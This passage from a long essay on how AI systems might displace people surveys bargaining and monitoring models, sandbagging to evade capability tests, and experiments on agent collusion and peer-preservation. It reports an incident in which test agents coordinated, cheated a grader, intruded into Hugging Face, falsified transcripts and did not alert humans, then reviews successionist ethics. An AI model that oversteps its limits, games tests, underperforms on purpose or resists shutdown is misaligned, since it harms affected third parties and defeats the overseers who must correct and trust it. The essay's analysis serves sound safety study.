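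A threat to do a fixed amount of damage deters an AI less as the AI grows. Damage of 30 is 30 per cent of the output of an AI that produces 100, but only 3 per cent for one that produces 1,000. The threat to chip production that Salib and Goldstein suggest might hold up better, since a larger AI also uses more chips, but the AI would have every reason to guard its factories. If people had only threats to offer, the AI would be better off without people and would keep looking for a way to disarm them.

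Enough leverage makes a good bargain possible for people, but the AI may still get nearly all the gains. For example, an AI might depend on people completely but be able to hold out longer than they can. If people would keep only half their former welfare after talks failed, an AI with enough bargaining power would need to offer them little more than that half, provided this was enough to keep them working. Mohseni tested the model on 16,384 combinations of parameter values. A bargain that would benefit both sides without any alignment existed in 62 per cent of them, but the two sides reached one in only 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges chosen, so they are not probabilities.

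Competition among people weakens their position further. If several identical groups can each supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until the winner gets no more than it would have had without a deal. People keep their leverage only where the AI cannot buy from someone else. In one example, 5 per cent of the population controls the supply of computing. Even with no alignment, this group stays better off than before until the AI is 92 per cent independent. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay better off than before when the AI is only half independent, because the example assumes that they bargain from a weaker position and have more to lose from a conflict. In that case, control over computing would protect most people only if the group that held it were generous.

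### How much an AI would have to care

Once people have no leverage left, they stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. For a fully independent AI that can dictate terms, the alignment must exceed

*required alignment = κ / (κ + s/e)*

where *e* is about 2.72. With *s* at 5, this is 0.84 for a capability of 10, 0.98 for 100 and 0.998 for 1,000. The individual figures depend on the units used for the AI's output and human welfare, so only the trend means anything. The more the AI could do with a fifth of the world's resources, the more it must value people to leave that fifth to them.

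People in an earlier period could foresee this and stop development while they still had leverage. Stopping may be wasteful, because a richer world could have made both sides better off. The AI might promise to share the gains, but people have little reason to trust a promise they will later be too weak to enforce. In a two-period example, people stop development in 65 per cent of the possible later situations even though continuing could have benefited both sides. The figure rises to 86 per cent at an alignment of 0.8, because the AI then treats people so well in the first period that they have more to lose. It falls to zero once alignment passes about 0.995. Mohseni therefore recommends building ways to hold AI to its promises before people lose the ability to stop development.

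People also have to know when to stop. Suppose they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and being allowed to continue is worth 100 to the AI. If evaluators detect that an AI is pretending to be weak 60 per cent of the time, the AI benefits on average from pretending whenever doing so sets it back by less than 40. In Mohseni's model, if highly capable AIs are not too common, both aligned and misaligned ones pretend to be weak. The tests then fail to reveal capability when people need to know it, and catching an AI pretending does not show that it is misaligned.

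### What changes with several AIs

Rivalry among AIs helps people who have something to sell. If people can work with only one of several AIs, the AIs will bid against each other until the price reaches the full value of people's help. If the AIs are 70 per cent independent of human help, people get 30 per cent of resources, however weak they would have been in a bargain with a single AI. At 90 per cent independence they get 10 per cent, whether there are two bidders or a thousand. At full independence they get nothing, because no AI will pay for help it does not need. Copies of one model, or models run by one developer, might also agree not to bid against each other.

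Rivalry also affects which AIs spread. Suppose that aligned AIs leave a fifth of resources to people, that misaligned ones leave nothing, and that each kind grows in proportion to what it keeps. Misaligned AIs then spread unless

*chance of detection × fraction of resources lost if detected ≥ share that aligned AIs leave to people*

If monitors detect half of the misaligned AIs and take 30 per cent of their resources, the expected loss is 15 per cent. This is less than the 20 per cent that an aligned AI gives up, so misaligned AIs take over. If the monitors take 50 per cent instead, the expected loss is 25 per cent and a few misaligned newcomers cannot spread. The penalty can come from a regulator, a developer who retires the system or customers who leave. Lo and Zhao's model also requires people to tell helpful systems from selfish ones.

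If AIs do the monitoring, misaligned AIs weaken it as they spread, because fewer honest monitors remain. In an example where honest monitors would detect 80 per cent of offenders and take half their resources, misaligned AIs die out if they start as less than half of the population and take over if they start as more than half. If honest monitors would detect only 50 per cent, the tipping point drops to a fifth of the population. More capable AIs may be better at hiding, so the tipping point could fall below the share of AIs that are misaligned even if that share has not grown. This is a good reason to choose monitors from outside the population they watch.

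Several AIs that each care a little about people may protect them less than expected. Each AI that cares wants people fed but would prefer another AI to feed them. In equilibrium, an AI gives nothing until every AI that cares more has given everything it has. Suppose two AIs each produce 50 of a total output of 100, and people need just over 20. The more generous AI gives 21 and has 29 left to invest, while the other invests all 50. The generous AI's share of output shrinks until even giving everything would not be enough. Mohseni proves that if even one AI with any resources cares too little, people's share eventually falls to the break-even level or below, which undermines the hope that one friendly AI among many could support everyone.

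However, the proof assumes that total output stays the same and that people always need the same share of it. If the economy grows while their needs stay fixed, the generous AI can support them with an ever smaller fraction of its income and need not keep falling behind. Land and energy are again the likely exceptions, because growth may not increase their supply.

A different model, from *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026), leads to a milder conclusion about trade with stronger agents. In this model, money circulates among agents, and each agent spends a fixed fraction of its money on each supplier, including itself. With two agents, neither buys from the other unless each finds a dollar spent on the other's products at least twice as useful as a dollar spent on its own, because buying from the other agent sends money away. If the first agent spends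 all its money on the second's products, the second ends up with all the money by buying only from itself. If the second also spends all its money on the first's products, it ends up with half, so those products must be at least twice as useful per dollar to make up for the loss.

Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AIs and two people, where any buyer gets more for a dollar from either AI than from either person. The AIs never buy from people, so people who bought from the AIs would gradually run out of money. In every equilibrium, each group trades only within itself, and the AIs bring people no economic benefit.

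The model leaves out much of what makes trade worthwhile. The amount of money is constant, and the usefulness of a dollar's worth of each product never changes. In a real market, people who were running out of money would lower their prices until the AIs found something worth buying, which is how countries with low productivity export. The model also has no land or energy, so people lose nothing when the AIs ignore them. In Mohseni's model, by contrast, people can lose what they had before, because the AI wants the same resources.

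### Whether the assumptions hold

Mohseni's conclusion that AI must be nearly perfectly aligned depends on what the paper calls insatiable goals. The value an AI gets from more resources must grow without limit compared with what people get from them. By contrast, an AI that wants a million paperclips will eventually have them, and it can then feed people with almost no loss to its goal. When Mohseni repeated the 16,384 tests with goals whose value did not grow with capability, no case required an alignment of 0.9 or more, compared with about 42 per cent of cases before. The requirement is also much weaker if AI makes people more productive as fast as it improves itself. If κ rises from 10 to 100 while *s* rises from 5 to 50, the required alignment stays at 0.84.

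Mohseni therefore accepts that Barnett's argument holds when AIs have limited goals and people want only food and comfort. People may also want to be able to correct the AI, which is much harder to secure. Even an AI with a modest goal has a reason to resist correction that would stop it from achieving that goal. Suppose people care as much about control as about consumption, and the AI has almost everything it wants. The AI would need an alignment of about 0.17 to accept correction that has a 10 per cent chance of changing its goal, and about 0.64 if the chance is 90 per cent.

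The assumption that the AI is a single party matters more for law. Salib and Goldstein also make it, and think it may be realistic because identical copies that coordinate would act as one. Mohseni argues that once people have lost their leverage, any law that still protects them needs an enforcer, and if the enforcer is an AI, people depend on how much it cares about them. But an AI enforcer might protect people's property because it worries about its own. In that case other AIs would impose the cost γ, and people would not need weapons or the AIs' affection to be protected. Most of Mohseni's results are for AIs that bargain as a single party, so they can't be used to test this possibility.

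How well property law would protect people depends partly on how much they own. Suppose people own 2 per cent of everything and the AIs own the rest. Seizing people's share would make the AIs about 2 per cent richer. If the seizure added more than 2 percentage points to the risk that property rights would collapse generally and the AIs would lose everything, they would do better to leave people alone. If people own 90 per cent, seizing it would make the AIs ten times as rich, and even a very high risk of collapse may not deter them. Property law would therefore be under most strain early on, when people still own nearly everything, though AIs are also least able to take it then. People with only 2 per cent would be as well off as before AI if AI had made resources fifty times as productive for them.

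AIs would have strong reasons to want secure property, because theft among them could be very profitable. Bostrom and Shulman observe that killing a country's human population destroys its economic production, whereas an attacker who hacks or replaces a population of digital minds can leave the hardware intact and take over what it produces. But the law the AIs agreed on might exclude people, as colonial courts excluded the earlier inhabitants. Following Hanson's advice to mix people and machines would make it harder to exclude people. A court could easily refuse to recognise titles to land that only people own, but it could hardly cancel the human shares in a company without alarming the AIs that held the rest.

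## How groups of AI agents have behaved so far

Since 2025, researchers have been able to watch groups of AI agents at work as well as model them. Four kinds of behaviour would count as evidence for displacement by several agents: favouring one another over people, coordinating without being told to, acquiring resources beyond those their owners gave them, and continuing to run without supplies from people. The last matters most, because people can still switch off agents that depend on them. For example, pricing programs that collude can overcharge customers for years while still depending on their owners for electricity.

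### Trade under scarcity

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, put groups of six agents into simulated worlds where they needed energy to keep running. Each agent began with 38 units, lost 3 a day and lost another 0.08 each time it called its language model. New energy came only from three cybersecurity puzzles a day, which gave 14, 22 and 34 units to whoever solved them. An agent that ran out of energy was permanently removed. The agents could send messages, vote, stand for office and give energy away, but nobody told them to trade or cooperate. The study ran 24 of these worlds for 25 simulated days each, using models from the GPT and DeepSeek families.

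In the twelve worlds of the main comparison, agents gave each other energy 86 times. In 34 of these cases, the recipient would have had too little energy for the next day's charge without the gift, and 30 of those recipients survived it. Agents also made loans, and candidates for office offered work in return for votes. One candidate promised another agent a puzzle, won the election, gave the work to others and later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it." Agents in two of the twelve worlds never gave anything away, and agents in a separate world without work sent 83 messages but transferred no energy.

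The rules of each world affected behaviour more than the wording of the instructions did. In half of the main worlds, the elected leader decided who could work on the puzzles. In the other half, a computer assigned the work at random and the leader had only a title. Leaders with real power gave themselves more of the work, and energy became more unequally distributed, although work went unassigned on fewer days. Deleting the instruction to survive changed little. But when agents could keep going whatever their energy level, transfers fell to one, from 41 in the matching worlds, while the agents continued to bargain over votes and work.

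These agents were poor at supporting themselves. In the twelve main worlds they earned 944 units in total, about a third of the 2,736 they had started with, and they lasted eleven days on average, one day less than an agent that did nothing would have lasted. The worlds contained no people, so the experiment can't show whether agents would favour each other over people. It also doesn't show that scarcity alone leads to loans and elections, because the models had learned from human writing, which contains many examples of both.

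### Prices without competition

Pricing is a simpler test of coordination, because economists can calculate what sellers would charge if they didn't coordinate. The usual benchmark is the Nash equilibrium, the set of prices at which no seller could earn more by changing only its own price. If agents keep prices above that level over many rounds, they are in effect colluding, even if they never discuss it.

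In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of identical agents that cared about future profits kept prices 22 per cent above the competitive level when they ran on DeepSeek-R1, and 57 per cent above it when they ran on a closed commercial model. Differences between the agents usually weakened the collusion. For instance, short-sighted agents undercut each other. But a difference in size could strengthen it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Explicitly telling the agents not to collude brought prices down almost to cost.

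Warnings were less effective in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026). DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set significantly higher prices under one wording of their instructions than under another, although neither asked for collusion. A warning lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Deducting the damages a court might be expected to award brought prices close to that level, and adding a new seller to the market lowered them most.

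Both studies used small artificial markets, and the extra profit would have gone to the agents' owners. The results are evidence that agents can coordinate without being told to, but not that agents gain anything for themselves. They are also relevant to the hope that rival AIs would bid against each other for people's help. Such bidding is less likely if the AIs are alike, since identical agents sustained high prices most easily, and more likely if new competitors can enter.

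### Favouring and protecting other AI

In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito and colleagues asked language models to choose between products, research papers and films from short descriptions, some written by people and some by a language model. The models chose the items with machine-written descriptions more often than a small group of human judges did. If companies let such models choose suppliers, people who write their own offers will lose business. They could recover it by having a model write the offer, so the bias disadvantages people who don't use AI more than people in general. It may only be a preference for familiar prose. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a similar problem, known as self-preference bias, when companies use one model to grade another.

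In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues gave models tasks that would lead to another model being shut down. Some models inflated the other model's scores or interfered with the shutdown, although nobody had asked them to protect it. The situations were invented, and a model may behave differently when the consequences are real.

Open networks of agents are a more natural setting to study, but people may be behind what the agents appear to do. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon claimed 1.5 million of them. The security company Wiz found in *Hacking Moltbook* that only about 17,000 people owned all these agents, and that the site could not tell whether an agent or a person had written a post. An apparent movement among the agents could therefore have been the work of a few people. Ruling that out requires the agents' own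 records of what they did and why, which investigators had in the next case.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, tested how well its models could exploit security flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents with some safeguards turned off, intending each to work alone without internet access. Two members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, later investigated. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 of the agents had communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

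The message board began when an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where others might find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. One of them wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." By 13 July, five days after the first message, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Most of this effort went into cheating on the test. According to OpenAI, the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they believed that the grading program would also check how they had obtained an answer, so they looked for ways to deceive it. Hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face's systems, largely in the hope of learning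 how the program worked. OpenAI's program did not in fact check how agents had obtained their answers.

The agents' organisation was elaborate but uneven. An agent with an unusually large budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and many recipients delegated parts of their work. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had worked on something that originated with this agent. The agents developed rules for reserving shared equipment and vetoing one another's plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. The rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about forty seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived.

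Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might help others pass. Many thought they had little to lose because they had already spoiled their own chances. "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," one reasoned. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest found that 97 were interested in the grader, while 21 mentioned helping their peers or the collective.

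The agents often recognised that they were going beyond what they were allowed to do. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulative. Such restraint was rare, and over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing joined in. One justified this by noting that the task was impossible and that its peers were joining in too. Between three and six agents in the whole collection considered alerting a human, but none did. Their failure to report is the closest the incident comes to agents favouring one another over people, though these few mostly reasoned that reporting was not their job or that they had nobody to report to.

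### Discovery and consequences

OpenAI had earlier warnings. Agents in training had begun leaving notes for each other in May, and on 27 June a security alert led staff to a message board that agents were using during a test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI took the affected system offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for security incidents did not yet understand that the agents were communicating, or how much this mattered.

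Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI, whose agents had carried it out. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by autonomous agents, but the company could not identify the model behind them. OpenAI received a separate alert on 19 July, linked its agents to the intrusion the next day, and announced this on 21 July. The agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models or datasets. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

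Hugging Face also used AI in its defence. AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and other agents then analysed a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. Commercial models had refused this work because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own hardware. This modestly supports the idea that people are safer with several AIs than with one. It also shows that a rival AI is useful only if people can get it to help when they need it.

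Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI and could not question the main model. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts while testing ways to fool the grader. The broad facts are fairly secure because OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts agree with them, but the findings about motives are less secure.

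These agents' cooperation came partly from their training. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and the main model to be unusually persistent. During training, some agents improvised other ways to communicate and were rewarded for the results, which strengthened the habit. OpenAI found that its models were over a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure in the same test when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. That is encouraging about those products, but developers will continue to test and use models internally without all of these protections.

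### Copies, rivals and dependence on people

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of the same unreleased model. They had no reason to compete, since one agent could pass its test without making another fail, and an agent usually lost little by sharing a trick. The incident is strong evidence that copies with compatible aims can act together even when their developer tries to keep them apart, but weak evidence about how rivals would behave if they wanted the same land or energy and had to divide it.

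The other 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so agents running on different models did cooperate, although both models came from the same company. In a separate test on 19 July, agents running on a third model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of an internal OpenAI system.

Models from different companies may be less independent than they seem. Gradient Institute cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If each had picked at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models. A company that uses one model to check another may therefore miss errors that both models make. But two models that make the same mistakes could still have different goals,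 for example if they work for rival clients.

The agents acquired resources. They stored files and reached the internet using other people's accounts and an outside computer that a cloud company's customer was renting. They did this to pass a test, and there is no evidence that they were trying to build up a lasting supply. All of them depended on computing that OpenAI provided and could cut off. Early on 12 July a large number stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack, probably because some unrelated process shut them down. The attack faded soon afterwards, before Hugging Face had locked out the remaining agents.

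Groups of agents have since become larger, but not independent. Lo and Zhao report that OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once in September 2026 on a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow. Such agents still need people to restart them after a shared failure. An agent that could pay for its own computing, or copy itself to hardware its owner didn't control, would be much stronger evidence for displacement than a larger group in one company's data centre.

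### Competition for work

People can also lose work to agents that never communicate with each other. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent's score is the share of projects in which its work is judged at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 per cent, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

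This is the clearest measure of how fast agents are catching up with people, but it doesn't translate directly into lost jobs. Clients who have 100 such projects and can easily recognise good work might try a cheap agent first, then hire professionals for the 59 projects where it failed. Clients who can't recognise good work may prefer to pay a professional they trust, because the agent fails more often than it succeeds. Clients also hire people to help them find out what they need, and projects that start with a finished brief don't include that work.

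American employment data are consistent with such competition but don't establish it. *1m+ missing jobs*, an Axios article from November 2026, describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. There were 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend predicted. The study attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

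AI probably doesn't explain all of the gap, because in April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and agents could do very little office work by themselves. Interest rates had also risen steeply over the previous year, and many companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. AI could still account for a growing part of the gap, since agents have improved a lot since then. To separate the causes, economists would need to compare similar companies that adopted AI at different times. If AI is responsible, the pattern would provoke little resistance, because people who never got a job are harder to organise than people who have just lost one.

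### Influence in private conversations

People may also give up influence one decision at a time. *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, examined 1.5 million conversations with the Claude chatbot. An automated system looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships and other personal matters.

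In one pattern, users asked what to say to a romantic interest, and the chatbot wrote their messages word for word, with instructions on when to send them, sometimes over more than a hundred exchanges. Some people who sent these messages later regretted it, and one wrote, "it wasn't me." Even a problem that occurs in only one in 2,000 conversations would occur 50,000 times a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations.

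Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The data came from conversations that users chose to rate, so the trend could reflect a change in the models, in how much people trusted them, or in who sent ratings. Users also rated the moderate and severe cases more favorably than the average conversation. A system that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering ones too. If developers train models to win approval, competition for users could unintentionally make the problem worse, much as Hendrycks expected would happen with flattery.

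The low rate of severe cases is only slightly reassuring about gradual disempowerment. The study measured what might happen to a person within a single conversation, and usually could not observe what they did afterwards. It also defined disempowerment by whether people see their situation accurately and act on their own values, not by how much power they have. An accountant who loses her job to an AI agent would not count as disempowered if she understood why and made sensible plans for living on less.

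## Why many transhumanists count this outcome as bad, and who disagrees

Agents that displaced people would be humanity's successors, and some people have hoped for such successors for decades. Transhumanism is a loosely defined movement to overcome the biological limits of human life with technology. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) called human nature a "half-baked beginning" and hoped that people would become posthuman, with far greater capacities than anyone has now. They might live for centuries, see infrared light, or understand things no human brain can. He also thought that a mind on silicon matters as much as one made of neurons. Yet he and many who share these hopes would call displacement by machines a catastrophe.

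The reason is that Bostrom wanted human beings to benefit from the posthuman future. He described the core transhumanist value as having the opportunity to explore posthuman ways of living, which ideally everybody should have. He borrowed a theory from the philosopher David Lewis, on which something is a value for you if you would want to want it after getting to know it perfectly and thinking about it as clearly as possible. A girl who has never heard a string quartet may already have the kind of character that would come to love one. Similarly, posthuman goods may already be values for people alive now, though they can't yet appreciate them. On this view, transhumanism aims to help human beings reach their own ideals and doesn't require anyone to prefer posthumans to humans.

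Bostrom made safety from existential risk the one non-negotiable condition for the transhumanist project. His definition of existential risk covers the extinction of intelligent life from Earth and any outcome that permanently and drastically curtails its potential. A world full of intelligent machines can meet that definition if their existence has little value. When people call displacement bad, they tend to combine several separate questions, including whether the machines' existence would have much value.

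### What would be lost

The machines might have no experiences. Bostrom called such a world an "uninhabited society", however rich and complex it became. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander observes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, that existing AI has nothing resembling them, and that capable AI may never need them. This is weak evidence either way, because brains are the only clear examples of conscious things we can study, and silicon might produce experience by other means.

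The uncertainty is a reason for caution, because nobody could reverse a replacement that turned out to be a mistake. If philosophers and scientists needed a thousand years to settle the question, the delay would take up one ten-millionth of the ten billion years in which a civilisation might spread through space. But a delay would be very bad for people alive today. Bostrom noted that about 150,000 people die every day, some 55 million a year, without technology that might have kept them alive, and he wanted it developed as soon as this could be done safely.

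Machines could also be conscious and still lack most of what makes life good. Yudkowsky argued in a 2009 essay, "Value is Fragile", that human values have many parts and that losing just one could ruin the rest. His best-known example is boredom. A mind with almost every human value except the desire for variety might find the best experience available to it and replay it forever, without noticing that anything was missing.

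The example shows that a short list of good things is a poor specification for a successor, but it is less convincing as a forecast. Uploads would start with a complete set of human values, including boredom, and competition would have to remove them. Curiosity is also useful. Alexander notes that even an AI that only wanted paperclips would study physics to build better paperclip machines, though he is less sure that art and music would survive. A life can also lack a good deal and still be worth living. Dogs have no philosophy and very little music, but most people think the world would be worse without them.

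People now alive would also lose their lives or their prospects, whatever the machines were like. Bostrom imagined someone instantly and painlessly killing all of the roughly six billion people then alive and replacing them with six billion very similar people. The world would contain as much happiness as before. He thought everyone should strongly resist this, because six billion people would die against their will, and he applied the same reasoning to replacement by posthumans.

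This objection is strongest if machines take the land and energy that people need to stay alive. It is much weaker if people live out long and comfortable lives, though they may still lose something they had reason to hope for. For example, a thirty-year-old woman who wants to upload herself will need hardware to run on. If competition sends every chip to whoever can earn the most with it, she may die at eighty even though it would have been easy to keep her alive.

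The objection also applies only to replacing people who are already alive. Bostrom allowed that people might reasonably want future generations to be posthuman if posthuman lives would be better. His replacement example therefore gives no reason to prefer human great-grandchildren to posthuman ones, as long as everyone alive today gets to live out their life.

The remaining objection is to how the successors come to exist. Bostrom recommended exploring posthuman life in small steps, because people can't know which parts of themselves they would be willing to give up until they learn more about the alternatives. But under competition, a company that edits an upload to make her work harder only has to check whether she earns more afterwards.

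One reply is that nobody chose human beings either. According to *why i am not a successionist*, some people argue that anyone who is glad that apes evolved into humans should be equally glad of an accurate simulation of the same process run much faster. But people are glad of human evolution partly because it produced them. Nearly any winner able to judge the competition would approve of it, so that approval is poor evidence that the competition produces good winners.

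### If the winners are conscious and happy

If the machines turn out to be conscious, with lives as happy and varied as anyone could wish, the worries about empty or monotonous minds disappear. People now alive would still be harmed, and their loss would be no smaller because the machines that gained by it enjoy life. The complaint about competition would still apply in a weaker form. The outcome would be good even though nobody chose it, but the risk would still have been wrong to take, just as a father has no right to stake the family house on a lottery ticket, even if he wins.

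Some people would object even to happy successors that harmed nobody. The essay *why i am not a successionist* favors letting humanity's actual descendants spread across the planets, more slowly and with less total welfare, over handing the future to an AI that was better by some objective measure. It makes an exception if human extinction is nearly inevitable anyway. This is a preference about inheritance, like a mother's choice to leave her house to her daughter instead of to a more deserving stranger. Bostrom couldn't base his own case on this preference, because *Transhumanist Values* rejects speciesism along with racism and calls for concern for all sentient beings, including artificial ones.

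Others might say that whoever wins the competition deserves to inherit the world. Bostrom thought that few people would defend this openly, but that some might well hold related ideas without admitting it, such as respect for the natural order or the belief that might makes right. He responded by imagining a plague that killed every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter than the mammals, but that would not make their victory good. The example refutes the idea that fitness alone confers a right to inherit. It doesn't refute the view that the winners would deserve the world because their lives were better than ours, which is closer to what most serious defenders of succession argue.

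### Strange descendants

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of uploads, or "ems", including how they would work, live in cities and get along with their own copies. *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes at length an earlier passage in which Hanson explained the purpose of such detail. He argued that a parent tempted to disown a son for refusing to fight in a war should first study the son's life, because the parent may discover that patriotism was only an opinion picked up in support of something more important. He added that foragers criticised nearby farmers, and farmers criticised industrial life, so people today should expect to dislike the next era too.

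Hanson thought that an era of uploads might contain far more creatures who considered their lives worth living and might be much better at preventing the extinction of civilisation. But if people studied their likely descendants closely and still wanted to disown them, he could not confidently say they were wrong.

In the discussion that followed, he also rejected the comparison between poorly paid uploads and slaves. Most people in history were poor without being slaves, and a poor upload would be free of hunger, cold and illness, in surroundings that would look luxurious to us. Another participant replied that the luxury would last only as long as it didn't distract uploads from work, since those indifferent to comfort would outcompete the others. But pleasant surroundings need not be distracting, and many people work better in them.

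Hanson's advice to look before judging is good, but the uploads' own testimony would be hard to assess. If employers copy the workers who say they love their jobs, nearly every worker will say so. Evolution shaped what humans enjoy in a similar way, so this isn't a reason to ignore the uploads. It would be more informative to ask uploads who had tried other ways of living, an approach that roughly follows Lewis's theory. The defence works best for descendants who remember a childhood and have friends. It is much less reassuring about AI systems that were never human, or about people who can't afford to become uploads.

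### Sutton and Faggella

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on machine learning, goes further than Hanson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is more or less inevitable because no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents will tend to gain resources and power over time. People who fear displacement start from similar premises. The last is the most doubtful, because the cleverest people in a society seldom rule it. Even if all four are true, they show only that succession will happen, not that it would be good or that people shouldn't try to prevent it.

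Sutton has a separate argument that succession would be acceptable. Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that Sutton compares making AI to having children, and asks whether a parent would want a button that could turn a child off for doing the wrong thing. Sutton sees nothing sacred about humans, and thinks they are the most interesting part of the universe for now but may not always be. He thinks it would be all right for people to disappear if they were keeping the universe from being as good as it could be.

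The comparison with children supports treating AI kindly better than it supports giving way to it. Parents can't switch their children off, but police in every society stop grown children from robbing their parents or letting them starve. Children also usually inherit property when their parents no longer need it. The AIs would belong to a handful of companies, and the people giving up their place would include billions who had no part in the decision and have children of their own.

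Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, holds that the purpose of developing advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", a mind so much more valuable than ours that it ought to direct the future of life. He has written of an intelligence as far above people as people are above rodents. He considers it a fantasy that humans, or anything much like them, could stay in charge forever, and he thinks all the love and happiness people have known may be a tiny part of what is possible. Bostrom would agree with that last point, since he compared people trying to imagine posthuman life to chimpanzees trying to imagine ours, but he concluded that people should have the chance to find out for themselves.

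Faggella's standard is hard to apply because someone has to decide what makes a successor worthy. Critics point out that simple criteria give absurd results when taken to extremes. If the criterion were complexity, for instance, random noise would rank highest on one standard mathematical definition. Faggella says life should expand "potentia", a term of his own. This avoids the problem with noise, but people could still disagree about whether a particular AI has enough potentia, and a developer with a product to launch would be a poor judge because of its financial interest in the answer.

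### Digital minds with strong claims

A better argument for giving machines a large share of the world starts from ordinary ideas about fairness. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) use the term "super-beneficiary" for a conscious machine that gets much more well-being from resources than people do. In one example, the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could keep ten digital minds going for a year, a total of 120 months of digital life. If energy were scarce and the digital lives were as good as human ones, anyone who wanted to do the most good would have a strong reason to favour the machines.

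Machines could become super-beneficiaries in several ways. They could copy themselves until they vastly outnumbered people, so that their combined claims were enormous even if each counted for no more than one person. They could also run faster, since a mind that doubles its speed, using roughly twice the hardware, has two years of experience in each calendar year. Speed matters to people who think morality should benefit those who already exist rather than create more of them, because it lets a single existing machine benefit from far more wealth than a person can.

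Machines might also feel more pleasure than people can. Evolution favored intense pain over equally intense pleasure in animals because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having young, whereas no single meal can improve those chances by nearly as much. An engineer designing a mind from scratch would not have to keep that imbalance. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, the engineer could make minds that were extremely easy to satisfy, such as one that only wanted there to be at least fourteen stars. Many philosophers would say that such a preference shouldn't count for much.

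People who reject utilitarianism face this problem too. A state might promise help to anyone who would otherwise die young. Digital minds might be fully mature when created and able to live for centuries, yet their owners might delete them after a week to make room for a newer version. Under the state's rule, a billion such minds could have a strong claim to help. Shulman and Bostrom warn that ignoring such claims could be a moral catastrophe, and that honouring them naively could be disastrous for humanity.

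They recommend reforming norms and institutions, and planning in advance which kinds of minds to create. There may also be much room for compromise. If digital minds made the world economy 10,000 times as large and people kept a hundredth of it, people would be a hundred times as rich as before, and the digital minds would give up only a hundredth of the total. But land and energy may not grow along with everything else, which would make compromise harder. Still, the strongest moral claim a machine could make would justify only a very unequal division, not the removal of everyone else. Competition also might not favor the minds with the strongest claims. It might favor miserable minds that need few resources to run, and leave the super-beneficiaries with nothing.

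### How the dispute became public

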